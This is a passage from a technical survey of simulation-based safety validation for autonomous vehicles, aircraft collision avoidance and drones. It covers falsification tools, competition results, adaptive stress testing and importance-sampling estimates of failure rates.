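Gradient methods calculate how the robustness changes with each number in $\theta$ and adjust $\theta$ to lower it, which requires a differentiable simulator. Because the robustness is calculated with a minimum and maximum, only one margin at one moment determines the gradient. In the three-moment example, that is the vertical margin at the third moment. Following the gradient can also lead to a narrow minimum that exists only because of a quirk in the simulator. *RADIUM* (2024) adds random noise to its steps, partly to avoid such failures.

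All these methods benefit from a faster simulator. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), a full drone simulation took over 24 seconds to reach a known fault. A surrogate, a simplified model that keeps only the behaviour relevant to one requirement, took less than half a second. At those speeds, 1,500 runs would take ten hours in the full simulation and about 12 minutes with the surrogate. Engineers still have to replay the failures in the full simulator, since the surrogate may have introduced them.

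### The tools

Two of the best-known tools come from the researchers who defined robustness. Fainekos co-developed S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox that searches for violations of temporal logic requirements and now has a Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo. Donzé wrote Breach, which several newer tools use to compute robustness.

VerifAI, Berkeley's toolkit, puts more emphasis on describing the environment. It works with Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. One line might place a pedestrian at a kerb, and another might make the pedestrian start walking after 7 to 15 seconds, with every delay equally likely. VerifAI samples from this distribution, runs the simulator, checks the requirement and stores the failures in a table for engineers to analyse. According to *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction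 Models in Simulation* (2021), researchers have used VerifAI to find faults in an aircraft taxiing system and then retrain the system.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied the test problems for FABRIC, also has a falsification category. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, compare eight tools with plain random sampling. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and usually up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The table shows how many trials found a violation, with the average number of simulations in the successful ones in brackets:

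| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) |
| Its engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) |
| A neural network moves a levitating magnet to its target | 10 (277) | 10 (53) | no result | 10 (127) |
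| Two cars in a group of five keep regaining a gap of 8 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) |

ATheNA uses simulated annealing with a score that combines robustness with a formula written by engineers who have studied the model. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent that builds the input step by step and is rewarded for behaviour that contributes to a violation. ForeSee, which Zhang and Arcaini helped to develop, avoids the scale problem by working on one part of the requirement at a time.

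Random sampling is hard to beat where violations are common. It needed fewer simulations than ATheNA on the second requirement, but failed completely on the first and last. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because the tools did not all attempt the same requirements and some needed separate tuning for each requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry also had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a given model.

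GLLMPro, a new entrant, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. In all ten trials, its first simulation broke the speed limit of 120. The prompt keeps signal names such as "throttle" and "brake", so GPT-5 could probably infer that full throttle without braking would break the limit. This public benchmark may also have been in GPT-5's training data. On another requirement for the five cars, GLLMPro found a violation in only seven of ten trials, while random sampling found one in all ten.

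The organisers rerun the submitted inputs to check the reported violations. The reruns did not confirm some of the violations reported by the tool FalCAuN, because it checks the signals only at separate points in time and can miss what happens in between.

### Trying simulated failures on real vehicles

Even a confirmed violation has only been shown to occur in a simulator. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI and Scenic to test a real car running Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 m apart, so the robustness was the minimum distance between them minus 2.5 m.

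The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated the requirement. The researchers then recreated seven of the cases on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. Of eight runs based on simulated failures, five were unsafe, including one collision. Of 15 runs based on safe simulations, 14 stayed safe. Eight runs of two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but they show that the search found real faults. Only the collision was due to a failure to detect the pedestrian. In four of the other five unsafe runs, including the one based on a safe simulation, the planning software kept switching between yielding and driving on.

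The results also varied widely between runs. In one case, the minimum distance was 4.78 m in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 m on the track. Part of the variation came from the equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Apollo also behaved differently when the researchers repeated the same simulation.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small rover whose network turns camera images directly into speed and turning commands. They searched for patches of noise, covering less than 10% of the image, that changed the network's steering as much as possible across 51 typical images. A large change in steering doesn't always make the rover leave the track, so they then simulated the whole loop. Finally, they ran 60 of the noise patterns once each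 on the real rover, half of them chosen because they had caused a failure in simulation. With two simulated runs per pattern, there were 120 comparisons:

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

The real rover reproduced 95% of the simulated failures, but a simulator that guessed at random would have been right about 72% of the time when it predicted a failure, because 43 of the 60 patterns made the real rover fail. More worryingly, 28 of the 59 safe verdicts (47%) were wrong.

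The tracks probably explain much of the difference from the car study. Fremont and colleagues used a detailed digital copy of their test site, whereas the simulated rover drove round a large oval and the real one round a U-shaped course with tighter turns. Some of the missed failures may therefore be due to the harder course rather than errors in the simulator's physics.

Simulators can also have errors that only show up in tests on a real vehicle. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports that a learned controller reached accelerations of about 4.9 g in simulation, which is more than ten times the friction limit and impossible for tyres on asphalt. The real car reached about half the friction limit. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) proposes using some of the few available real runs to test situations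 that are safe in simulation, because any failures the simulator missed would be there.

### When the search finds nothing

None of the ARCH-COMP tools found a violation for a steam condenser whose recurrent neural network controller has to keep the pressure within a narrow band. The controller may be safe, or the tools may have searched badly. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso, then executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, says that confidence in a system grows the longer a search runs without finding a failure, but he doesn't think such searches are enough for formal approval.

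Random sampling lets a tester calculate how much confidence is justified when no violation is found. If a share $p$ of the inputs causes a violation, $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. This calculation doesn't work for a guided search, because its runs are not independent. The ten random trials on the car's speed limit made up 15,000 runs, none of which found a violation. The probability of that would be below 5% if $p$ were above 0.02%. Yet a violation exists, and causing it probably takes little more than holding the accelerator down. Failures can occupy a tiny part of the input space and still be common on the road, which is why other methods weight the search by likelihood or estimate a failure rate.

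Coverage measures are meant to show how thoroughly a search has explored the possible inputs. The simplest divides the input space into cells and counts how many contain at least one test. This can reveal a neglected region, such as encounters in which the intruder comes from behind. But with seven variables and ten intervals for each, there are 10 million cells, and 1,500 simulations reach at most 0.015% of them.

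One safe test doesn't show that its whole cell is safe. If engineers knew that robustness changes by at most 10 ft for every 1 ft/s of intruder speed, a run with a robustness of 50 ft would rule out violations within 5 ft/s of the speed tested, with everything else unchanged. Such a limit is difficult to establish for a neural controller, and robustness can jump when a controller switches between advisories.

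Part-X, a search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, instead estimates what share of the input space violates the requirement, with a 95% confidence interval. For the last requirement in the ARCH-COMP table, it found no violations and gave an upper limit of zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten trials. A very small violating region could explain this. Part-X also gave an upper limit of zero for a gearbox requirement, which is harder to explain because Part-X itself found violations in all ten trials. Random sampling needed only about 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that more than 1% of the input space violates that requirement. Khandait and colleagues publish these intervals without analysing them in depth.

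Even an accurate coverage figure applies only to the inputs the simulator can vary. Sohail and colleagues could have tried any number of noise patterns on the simulated oval track without testing the rover on the real track's tighter turns.

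## Adaptive stress testing: finding the most likely failure

A falsification tool usually stops at the first violation it finds, even if that violation depends on a very unlikely chain of events. Adaptive stress testing also searches in a simulator, but it uses a probability model of the disturbances to look for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the method and how they used it on prototypes of ACAS X as members of its validation team.

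Likelihood matters because in many settings a failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no controller could then avoid the crash. A search for any failure can return many such cases, none of which would help the designers. If drivers rarely swerve in the model, a search for the most likely failure will rank these crashes below failures that involve only ordinary driving, which a controller should be able to handle.

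### How likely a trajectory is

Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, $w_t$ all the disturbances at that step, and $F$ the set of failure states. The problem is

$$\max_{w_0,\dots,w_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(w_t \mid x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_T \in F,$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the disturbances. For two aircraft, $w_t$ might contain the turn and climb rates that the pilots choose in one second, and $p$ would come from an encounter model. The disturbances include everything random in the simulation, so choosing them fixes the whole trajectory.

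Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per step. If a disturbance follows a normal distribution, a value $z$ standard deviations from the mean contributes $-z^2/2$ plus a constant. Suppose a system fails when its disturbances over three steps add up to three standard deviations. One disturbance of three standard deviations lowers the sum by $3^2/2 = 4.5$, while three disturbances of one standard deviation lower it by $3 \times 1^2/2 = 1.5$. The difference is 3, so the spread-out failure is $e^3$, or about 20, times more likely.

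The same total spread over 30 steps would incur a penalty of only 0.15. The search therefore tends to find long runs of small disturbances that all push in the same direction, which a tester who tries one large shock at a time would miss.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other single failure trajectory. It does not bound the total probability of failure. In the three-step example, about 4% of random runs have disturbances that add up to three or more, and this figure can't be worked out from the likelihood of the most likely failure alone.

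### The simulator and the reward

The simulator has to provide three functions. The first resets it to a starting state. The second applies one set of disturbances, advances the simulation one step, and returns the likelihood of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred. The third checks whether the run has ended, in a failure or at the time limit.

A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, then acts as an adversary. Its actions are the disturbances, and its reward at each step is

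$$R = \begin{cases} R_F & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,}\\ \log p(w_t \mid x_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

The failure bonus $R_F$ is zero or positive. The miss distance $d$ guides the search as robustness does in falsification. For two aircraft, $d$ can be the smallest distance between them.

The penalty for missing has to be large compared with the log-likelihoods. The next table applies two penalties to the three-step example, with $R_F = 0$ and the constants left out:

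| Disturbances | Log-likelihood | Short of failure by | Total, penalty of 1 per unit | Total, penalty of 10 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −30 |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −11 |
| 3, 0, 0 | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With the small penalty, both safe runs score higher than the single jump, so a program that found the jump first might abandon it for a run with no failure. With the large penalty, both failures score higher than both safe runs, and the likelier failure still scores highest. The reward doesn't depend on how severe a failure is, so once the program has found a failure, it searches only for a likelier one.

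Many simulators don't let an outside program read or set their internal state. The FAA supplied ACAS X to Lee and colleagues as compiled software with its state hidden, so they had the adversary choose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the adversary can return to any earlier point by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. The system under test can remain a black box, but the simulator must still report how likely each disturbance was.

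### Two ways to search

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose branches are the seeds it has tried. In each iteration, it follows promising branches from the starting state, adds a new point to the tree, and completes the run with random seeds. It then uses the total reward to update the average for every branch on the path. To choose among the seeds $a$ it has already tried at a point $n$, it takes the one with the highest value of

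$$Q(n,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(n)}{N(n,a)}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average reward after that seed, $N(n)$ counts visits to the point, and $N(n,a)$ counts how often the search has chosen the seed there. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and $c$ sets how strongly.

With so many possible seeds, the search could try a new one every time and gather little information about any of them. A rule called progressive widening therefore allows a new seed at a point in the search only while the number already tried there is below $kN(n)^\alpha$. With the values Lee and colleagues used, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a point has about 25 seeds after 100 visits.

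Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network takes the state of the simulation and outputs an average for each disturbance. The program draws disturbances around these averages, runs a batch of simulations, and adjusts the network so that choices with better-than-expected results become more common. This allows small corrections, such as making a pedestrian walk slightly slower. Tree search that chooses seeds can't make such corrections, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances.

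### Testing the ACAS X prototype

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS Xa, the airliner version. It uses a table rather than a neural network, but the search works the same way for both. Both aircraft had ACAS X and perfect sensors. The simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after any later one. The adversary controlled all of their flying when there was no advisory, and only their turns and speed when there was one.

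The researchers drew 100 starting situations from an encounter model and ran 2,000 iterations of tree search on each, with up to 50 one-second steps. Tree search found an NMAC in 18 of them, while random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting situations were chosen to be dangerous and the adversary was designed to cause an NMAC.

Most of the NMACs had several causes. In one, the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot was below the intruder when the climb began. In others, a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before obeying it, or suddenly climbed or descended towards the other aircraft as they were about to pass. Alerting earlier could help with such manoeuvres but would also cause more unnecessary alerts, so the designers need to know how likely these cases are.

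With three aircraft flying towards the same point, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 situations. Some exposed a design weakness. The systems coordinate in pairs so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that gets contradictory messages from the other two normally stays level while they avoid it. In the failures, all three got contradictory messages and an instruction to follow the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The search found this fault with no prior information about it. The ACAS X team already knew about the fault and was working on it, as was the TCAS team.

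### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Differential adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely case in which the system under test fails and a baseline does not. Two simulators, one for each system, run side by side with the same seeds. The adversary gains the failure bonus if the system under test fails and loses the same amount if the baseline fails. If neither fails, it scores $d_2 - d_1$, the baseline's miss distance minus that of the system under test. Its reward also includes the log-likelihoods from both simulators. Once the two systems give different advisories, the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in each simulator, so the two encounters do not always stay identical.

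Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each:

| System that has to fail | Baseline | Paths with an NMAC | Starting situations with an NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

They find it reassuring that this agrees with random simulation. In nearly six million random encounters, the same version of ACAS X had an NMAC probability of $1.744\times10^{-4}$, compared with $2.179\times10^{-4}$ for TCAS. The random encounters are much better evidence of which system is safer. Paths from the same starting situation may be nearly the same encounter, so the counts to compare are 10 and 22. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20. The counts also depend on how easily the search finds each system's failures.

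The individual encounters are more useful because they show what the designers gave up. ACAS X's later alerts leave less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, each aircraft was moving vertically towards the other at more than 70 ft/s, and so covered more than 350 ft during the pilot's five-second delay. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could, and a stronger advisory in the same direction then brought them back together. With TCAS, the same encounter led to no advisory and no NMAC.

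The TCAS failures often involved reversals. Two aircraft approached head-on at almost the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed. It then reversed the advisories, but because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft crossed twice more and came too close the third time. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and did not reverse its first advisories.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

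Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 mph. The adversary set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, six numbers per pedestrian at every step. The car followed a simple driving rule that ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. The researchers used this known weakness to compare tree search with deep reinforcement learning:

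| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, close to the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search does, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. They also multiplied the tree-search figures by 100 because they judged that 100 runs were needed to be confident in the result. A single tree search took only about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision in the second scenario. Deep learning's better rewards are stronger evidence in its favour. Tree search couldn't reduce the sensor errors to zero, and these small errors added up, but even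 without them its rewards were −71, −15 and −104.

The second scenario's collision was also the only one that gave the designers something to fix. The pedestrian walked almost straight ahead, and the car hit them because it reacted too late. The researchers suggest extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrians were to blame for the collisions.

These rewards don't quite measure likelihood. At each step, the adversary loses $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbances from their average, in standard deviations. If $M$ has its usual definition, the single jump in the three-step example scores $-\log 4 = -1.39$ and the three small steps score $-3\log 2 = -2.08$. The search would then favor the jump, although it is 20 times less likely. Some later studies subtract $M$ itself, which gives the two the same score. Koren, Corso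 and Kochenderfer recommend a reward proportional to the log-probability, which ranks the two correctly, although their crossing example still uses $M$.

Changing the starting positions or speeds can lead to a different failure, but training a new network for every combination takes too long. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained one network for a range of starting conditions. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it needs only the starting conditions and its own last action, not the simulator's state. They divided five starting quantities into two intervals each, which gives 32 regions. Tree search, started from the centre of each region, found 21 collisions. The new network found 25 from the same centres, and it found a collision in all 32 regions when it could start anywhere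 in them. A search limited to the centres would have missed its most likely collision, which started elsewhere.

### A flight management system

An airliner's flight management system includes a trajectory predictor, which turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path for the autopilot. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested a predictor still in development. The predictor calculates the whole path at once, so the adversary chose 12 waypoints and the winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles, one after another, and ran the predictor only when the list was complete. A failure was a turn whose reported length differed by more than 10 ft from the length calculated from its radius and angle. The reward also counted the size of the error, so the search looked for failures that were both likely and severe.

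Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | First failure in run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts random sampling towards failures | 24 | 249 |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Random routes from the existing navigation database | 0 | – |

The last method represents the developers' usual approach of working through the database, and it would have given them no sign of a problem. In one failure that only adaptive stress testing found, two waypoints were about 486 ft apart, and the predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past its proper end.

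The 4,394 failures represent far fewer separate faults. Many come from two identical waypoints in a row, and others differ only slightly because the search keeps improving a failure once it has found one. Moss and colleagues also point out that each case would have to run on the full flight management system to show how it affects a flight.

### Drones and other recent uses

NASA's *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* also applies the method to small drones, using deep reinforcement learning to search for near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters with a prototype of the ACAS sXu collision avoidance system. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems, where the disturbances include weather and sensor noise.

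*A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) makes a disturbance stronger until the drone's controller fails. In one example, gusts increase from 0 to 5 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, and a test can end when the success rate falls to 10%. This shows how much wind a controller can tolerate on average, but it would not find a short sequence of weak gusts that happens to upset the controller.

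*RL-STPA* (2026) begins with a list of ways a learned drone controller could cause harm. The controller might fail to avoid an obstacle, avoid one that isn't there, react too late, or turn too weakly. The analysts then fly the simulated drone past clusters of trees, with and without wind, to look for these faults. Such a list can help engineers define what counts as a failure, which they must do before adaptive stress testing starts. But the list is limited to what the analysts think of, while the adversary can find combinations nobody expected.

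### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Ranking failures by likelihood doesn't always remove the unhelpful ones, although it was supposed to. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used tree search to find 25 failures at a pedestrian crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. The researchers tried two changes to the reward, in separate experiments.

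The first change is a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. The program divides each path into $n$ segments and takes the centre of each. The difference between two paths is the average distance between matching centres $c_i$ and $c'_i$:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_i - c'_i \rVert.$$

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
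| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the original search had missed, although pedestrians were still at fault in most of the results. The bonus depends on where people and cars went, not on why the failure happened, so two different routes to the same unavoidable collision can still earn it. The search also accepts less likely failures in order to find more varied ones.

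The second change uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and proper responses to danger. A collision counts only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. In a test with one pedestrian, the original reward mostly produced collisions that were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one case, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian.

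Whether the car is blamed for a collision depends on the parameter values in the rules. Corso and colleagues set the car's response time to zero because the simulated car reacts instantly. With their values, a car at 12.5 m/s following one at 11.1 m/s has to stay about 2.4 m behind. With a response time of one second, the safe distance would be about 17 m, and much more of the car's driving would count as improper. A collision that the car could have avoided without breaking any rule would also disappear from the results.

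More recent work tries to judge which car created the danger. In *Dynasto* (2026), the adversary drives another car, and the reward penalises collisions caused by its own unsafe driving. The program goes back to the moment when the adversary began the dangerous manoeuvre and checks whether the adversary had kept a safe distance. As a result, a larger share of the remaining collisions are ones in which the tested car should have done better.

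A single failure also leaves out most of what can go wrong. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe the result of adaptive stress testing as the mode, or highest point, of the failure distribution. Suppose one failure has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand variations of another have a probability of one in ten million each. The search would return the first, although the second kind is 100 times more likely in total. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a related method that describes the most likely failures in temporal logic. It instead trains a generative model to produce many different failures for any given traffic situation.

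### When the disturbance model is wrong

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer say that the method is "not a silver bullet" because it needs accurate models of everyone involved. If real disturbances were twice as large as the model assumes, the spread-out failure in the three-step example would be only about twice as likely as the single jump, not 20 times. It would still be the more likely of the two, but with several kinds of disturbance, an error in modelling one of them can also change which failure is most likely.

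Lee and colleagues also assume that the disturbances at different times are independent once the current state is known. Real sensor errors often last for several seconds. If the same error lasted through all three steps of the example, one standard deviation would be enough to cause a failure, and the failure probability would rise from about 4% to 16%. A model could represent lasting errors by making the error part of the state.

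Human behaviour is harder to model. In the pedestrian study, the simulated people keep to their course on average and ignore the car. The researchers chose the size of the random variations themselves and left a more realistic model to future work. The ACAS X model came from radar data, but it still gave sudden manoeuvres too high a probability because the simulator left out the effect of the traffic alert that first warns real pilots of nearby aircraft.

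The likelihoods are also hard to interpret on their own. Lee and colleagues give one of their two-aircraft NMACs a value of $5.3\times10^{-18}$, but this is a probability density, not the chance that the encounter will happen. Its size depends on the units of the disturbances and the number of steps. It is useful for ranking encounters of the same length, but less reliable for comparing one that lasts 36 seconds with one that lasts 48.

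### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

The search found no NMAC in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, but Lee and colleagues don't treat these as safe. Tree search approaches the best answer as the number of iterations grows without limit, but this doesn't show whether 2,000 iterations were enough. The program can also get stuck on one kind of failure and never reach a more likely one, so a failure it finds isn't necessarily the most likely.

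A search can miss failures. In the pedestrian study, tree search found 21 collisions from 32 starting points. Recurrent networks, each trained for one of those points, found 30, so tree search had missed at least nine. Engineers can make a missed failure less likely by repeating the search with a different solver and more computing time. But Katz and colleagues point out that stress testing gives no guarantee, since it doesn't cover every possible scenario.

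## Estimating how often a system fails

A failure found by a search gives designers something to fix, but a regulator also needs to know how much risk remains, which a single failure can't show. Adaptive stress testing is designed to steer simulations towards failures, so a near mid-air collision (NMAC) that it finds might represent one encounter in a thousand or one in a trillion.

In their textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues treat falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques. The quantity to estimate is the total probability of all the runs that fail. If $x$ stands for everything random in a run, $p(x)$ for its probability density and $F$ for the set of failing runs, this is

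$$P_F = \int \mathbb{1}[x \in F]\; p(x)\, dx,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[x \in F]$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once per billion hours, as Levy and Perl point out in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). An encounter simulator gives near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per encounter, so engineers need to know how many encounters an aircraft has per hour to convert the result to an hourly rate.

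### How many runs plain simulation needs

Monte Carlo simulation draws runs from $p$ and counts the failures. Setting $(1-P_F)^n$, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean, to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

$$P_F \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* gives the relative error of the Monte Carlo estimate as roughly $1/\sqrt{nP_F}$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $P_F$ is the probability of failure. Since $nP_F$ is the expected number of failures, a 10% relative error requires about 100 failures.

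| Failure probability | Clean runs to support it at 95% | Runs to measure it within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

At one second per run, the bound in the last row would take 95 years of computing, and the measurement about 3,200 years. If the system fails once during the three billion runs for the bound, the total needed rises to about 4.7 billion. Retraining the network restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

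### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from another distribution $q$ that produces failures more often, then corrects for the distortion. Each failure counts not as 1 but as the ratio of its true density to its sampling density:

$$\hat P_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i \in F]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

If $q$ makes a certain failure a thousand times more common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is exactly $P_F$ on average, provided that $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

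If the earlier system with three standard normal disturbances instead fails only when they add up to nine or more, its true failure probability is about one in ten million. Plain simulation would need a billion runs to measure that probability within 10%. If engineers draw each disturbance from a normal distribution with mean 3 instead of 0, half the runs fail. Each failing run with total $S$ counts as $e^{13.5-3S}$ of a failure, which is about 1.4 millionths when $S = 9$. About 600 runs then give the same accuracy.

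### How the cross-entropy method adapts the sampling

The right shift is obvious in this example, but not in a simulator with hundreds of disturbances. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the ideal $q$ is the natural distribution restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal $P_F$, so one run would give the exact answer. But writing down this distribution requires already knowing $P_F$.

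The cross-entropy method looks for the closest match to it within a simple family, such as normal distributions. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current $q$ and simulate them.
2. Rank them by how close they came to failure, and keep the closest 10%, or all the failures if there are more.
3. Fit a new $q$ to the runs kept, giving each the weight $p/q$.

For a normal distribution, the new centre is the weighted average of the runs kept. In the example, with very large batches and only the centre allowed to move, the rounds go like this:

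| Round | Average total of the disturbances | Total needed to be kept | Share of runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 3% |
| 4 | 8.3 | 9 | 35% |
| Final estimate | 9.3 | – | 57% |

The method works even if no run in the first batch fails, as long as we can measure which runs came closest to failing. Katz and colleagues describe it as a systematic way to bias an encounter model towards near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

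### A precise estimate can be wrong

Suppose the same system also fails when the disturbances add up to −8 or less. This second failure has a probability of 1.9 in a million, so the total failure probability is about 2 in a million. With each disturbance drawn around 3, a run has practically no chance of reaching −8. The 600 runs still give an estimate of one in ten million, with a reported error of 10%, although the true figure is 20 times higher. More runs would shrink the reported error without changing the estimate, because the error calculation uses only the failures that occurred.

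Engineers sometimes draw a tenth of the runs from $p$, which caps every weight at 10 and helps keep a few enormous weights from dominating the result. Here, though, those 60 runs would have only about a 0.01% chance of hitting the missing failure. A separate falsification search is a better check, because a counterexample far from where $q$ puts its runs shows that $q$ is missing a failure.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible $q$. It is a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into data step by step, and it produces whole sequences of disturbances. The network takes a desired robustness as an input. In each round, it generates sequences for robustness values between the current threshold and failure, the simulator measures their actual robustness, and the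 threshold drops, usually to the median. The network then trains on all the runs so far that fall below a threshold.

Besides a two-dimensional toy problem, they tested it on four simulated machines:

| System | Random numbers per run | Failure probability | Plain runs | Runs to train the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that has to stay upright | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million | 50,000 |
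| Car crossing a junction | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million | 100,000 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion | 100,000 |
| F-16 that has to pull out of a dive | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million | 100,000 |

For the lander, the diffusion model used 20,000 times fewer runs than plain simulation, but it supplied only failures. The plain runs supplied both the probabilities in the table and at least 1,000 failures for comparison. To get a probability from the diffusion model, engineers would need the density $q$ of each generated sequence to compute the weights. Diffusion models can potentially provide this density.

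For the F-16, 98% of the genuine failures had a generated one close by, compared with 34% for an older method, the cross-entropy method with a mixture of two normal distributions. On the lander, the cross-entropy method produced no failures. Adaptive stress testing, also an older method, made 91% of its lander runs fail but came close to only 3% of the genuine failures, because it is designed to find the single most likely one. However, Delecki and colleagues could measure this coverage only because they had the genuine failures from plain simulation, and those failures would not be available for a system that fails once in a billion runs.

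### Estimating from a few hundred runs

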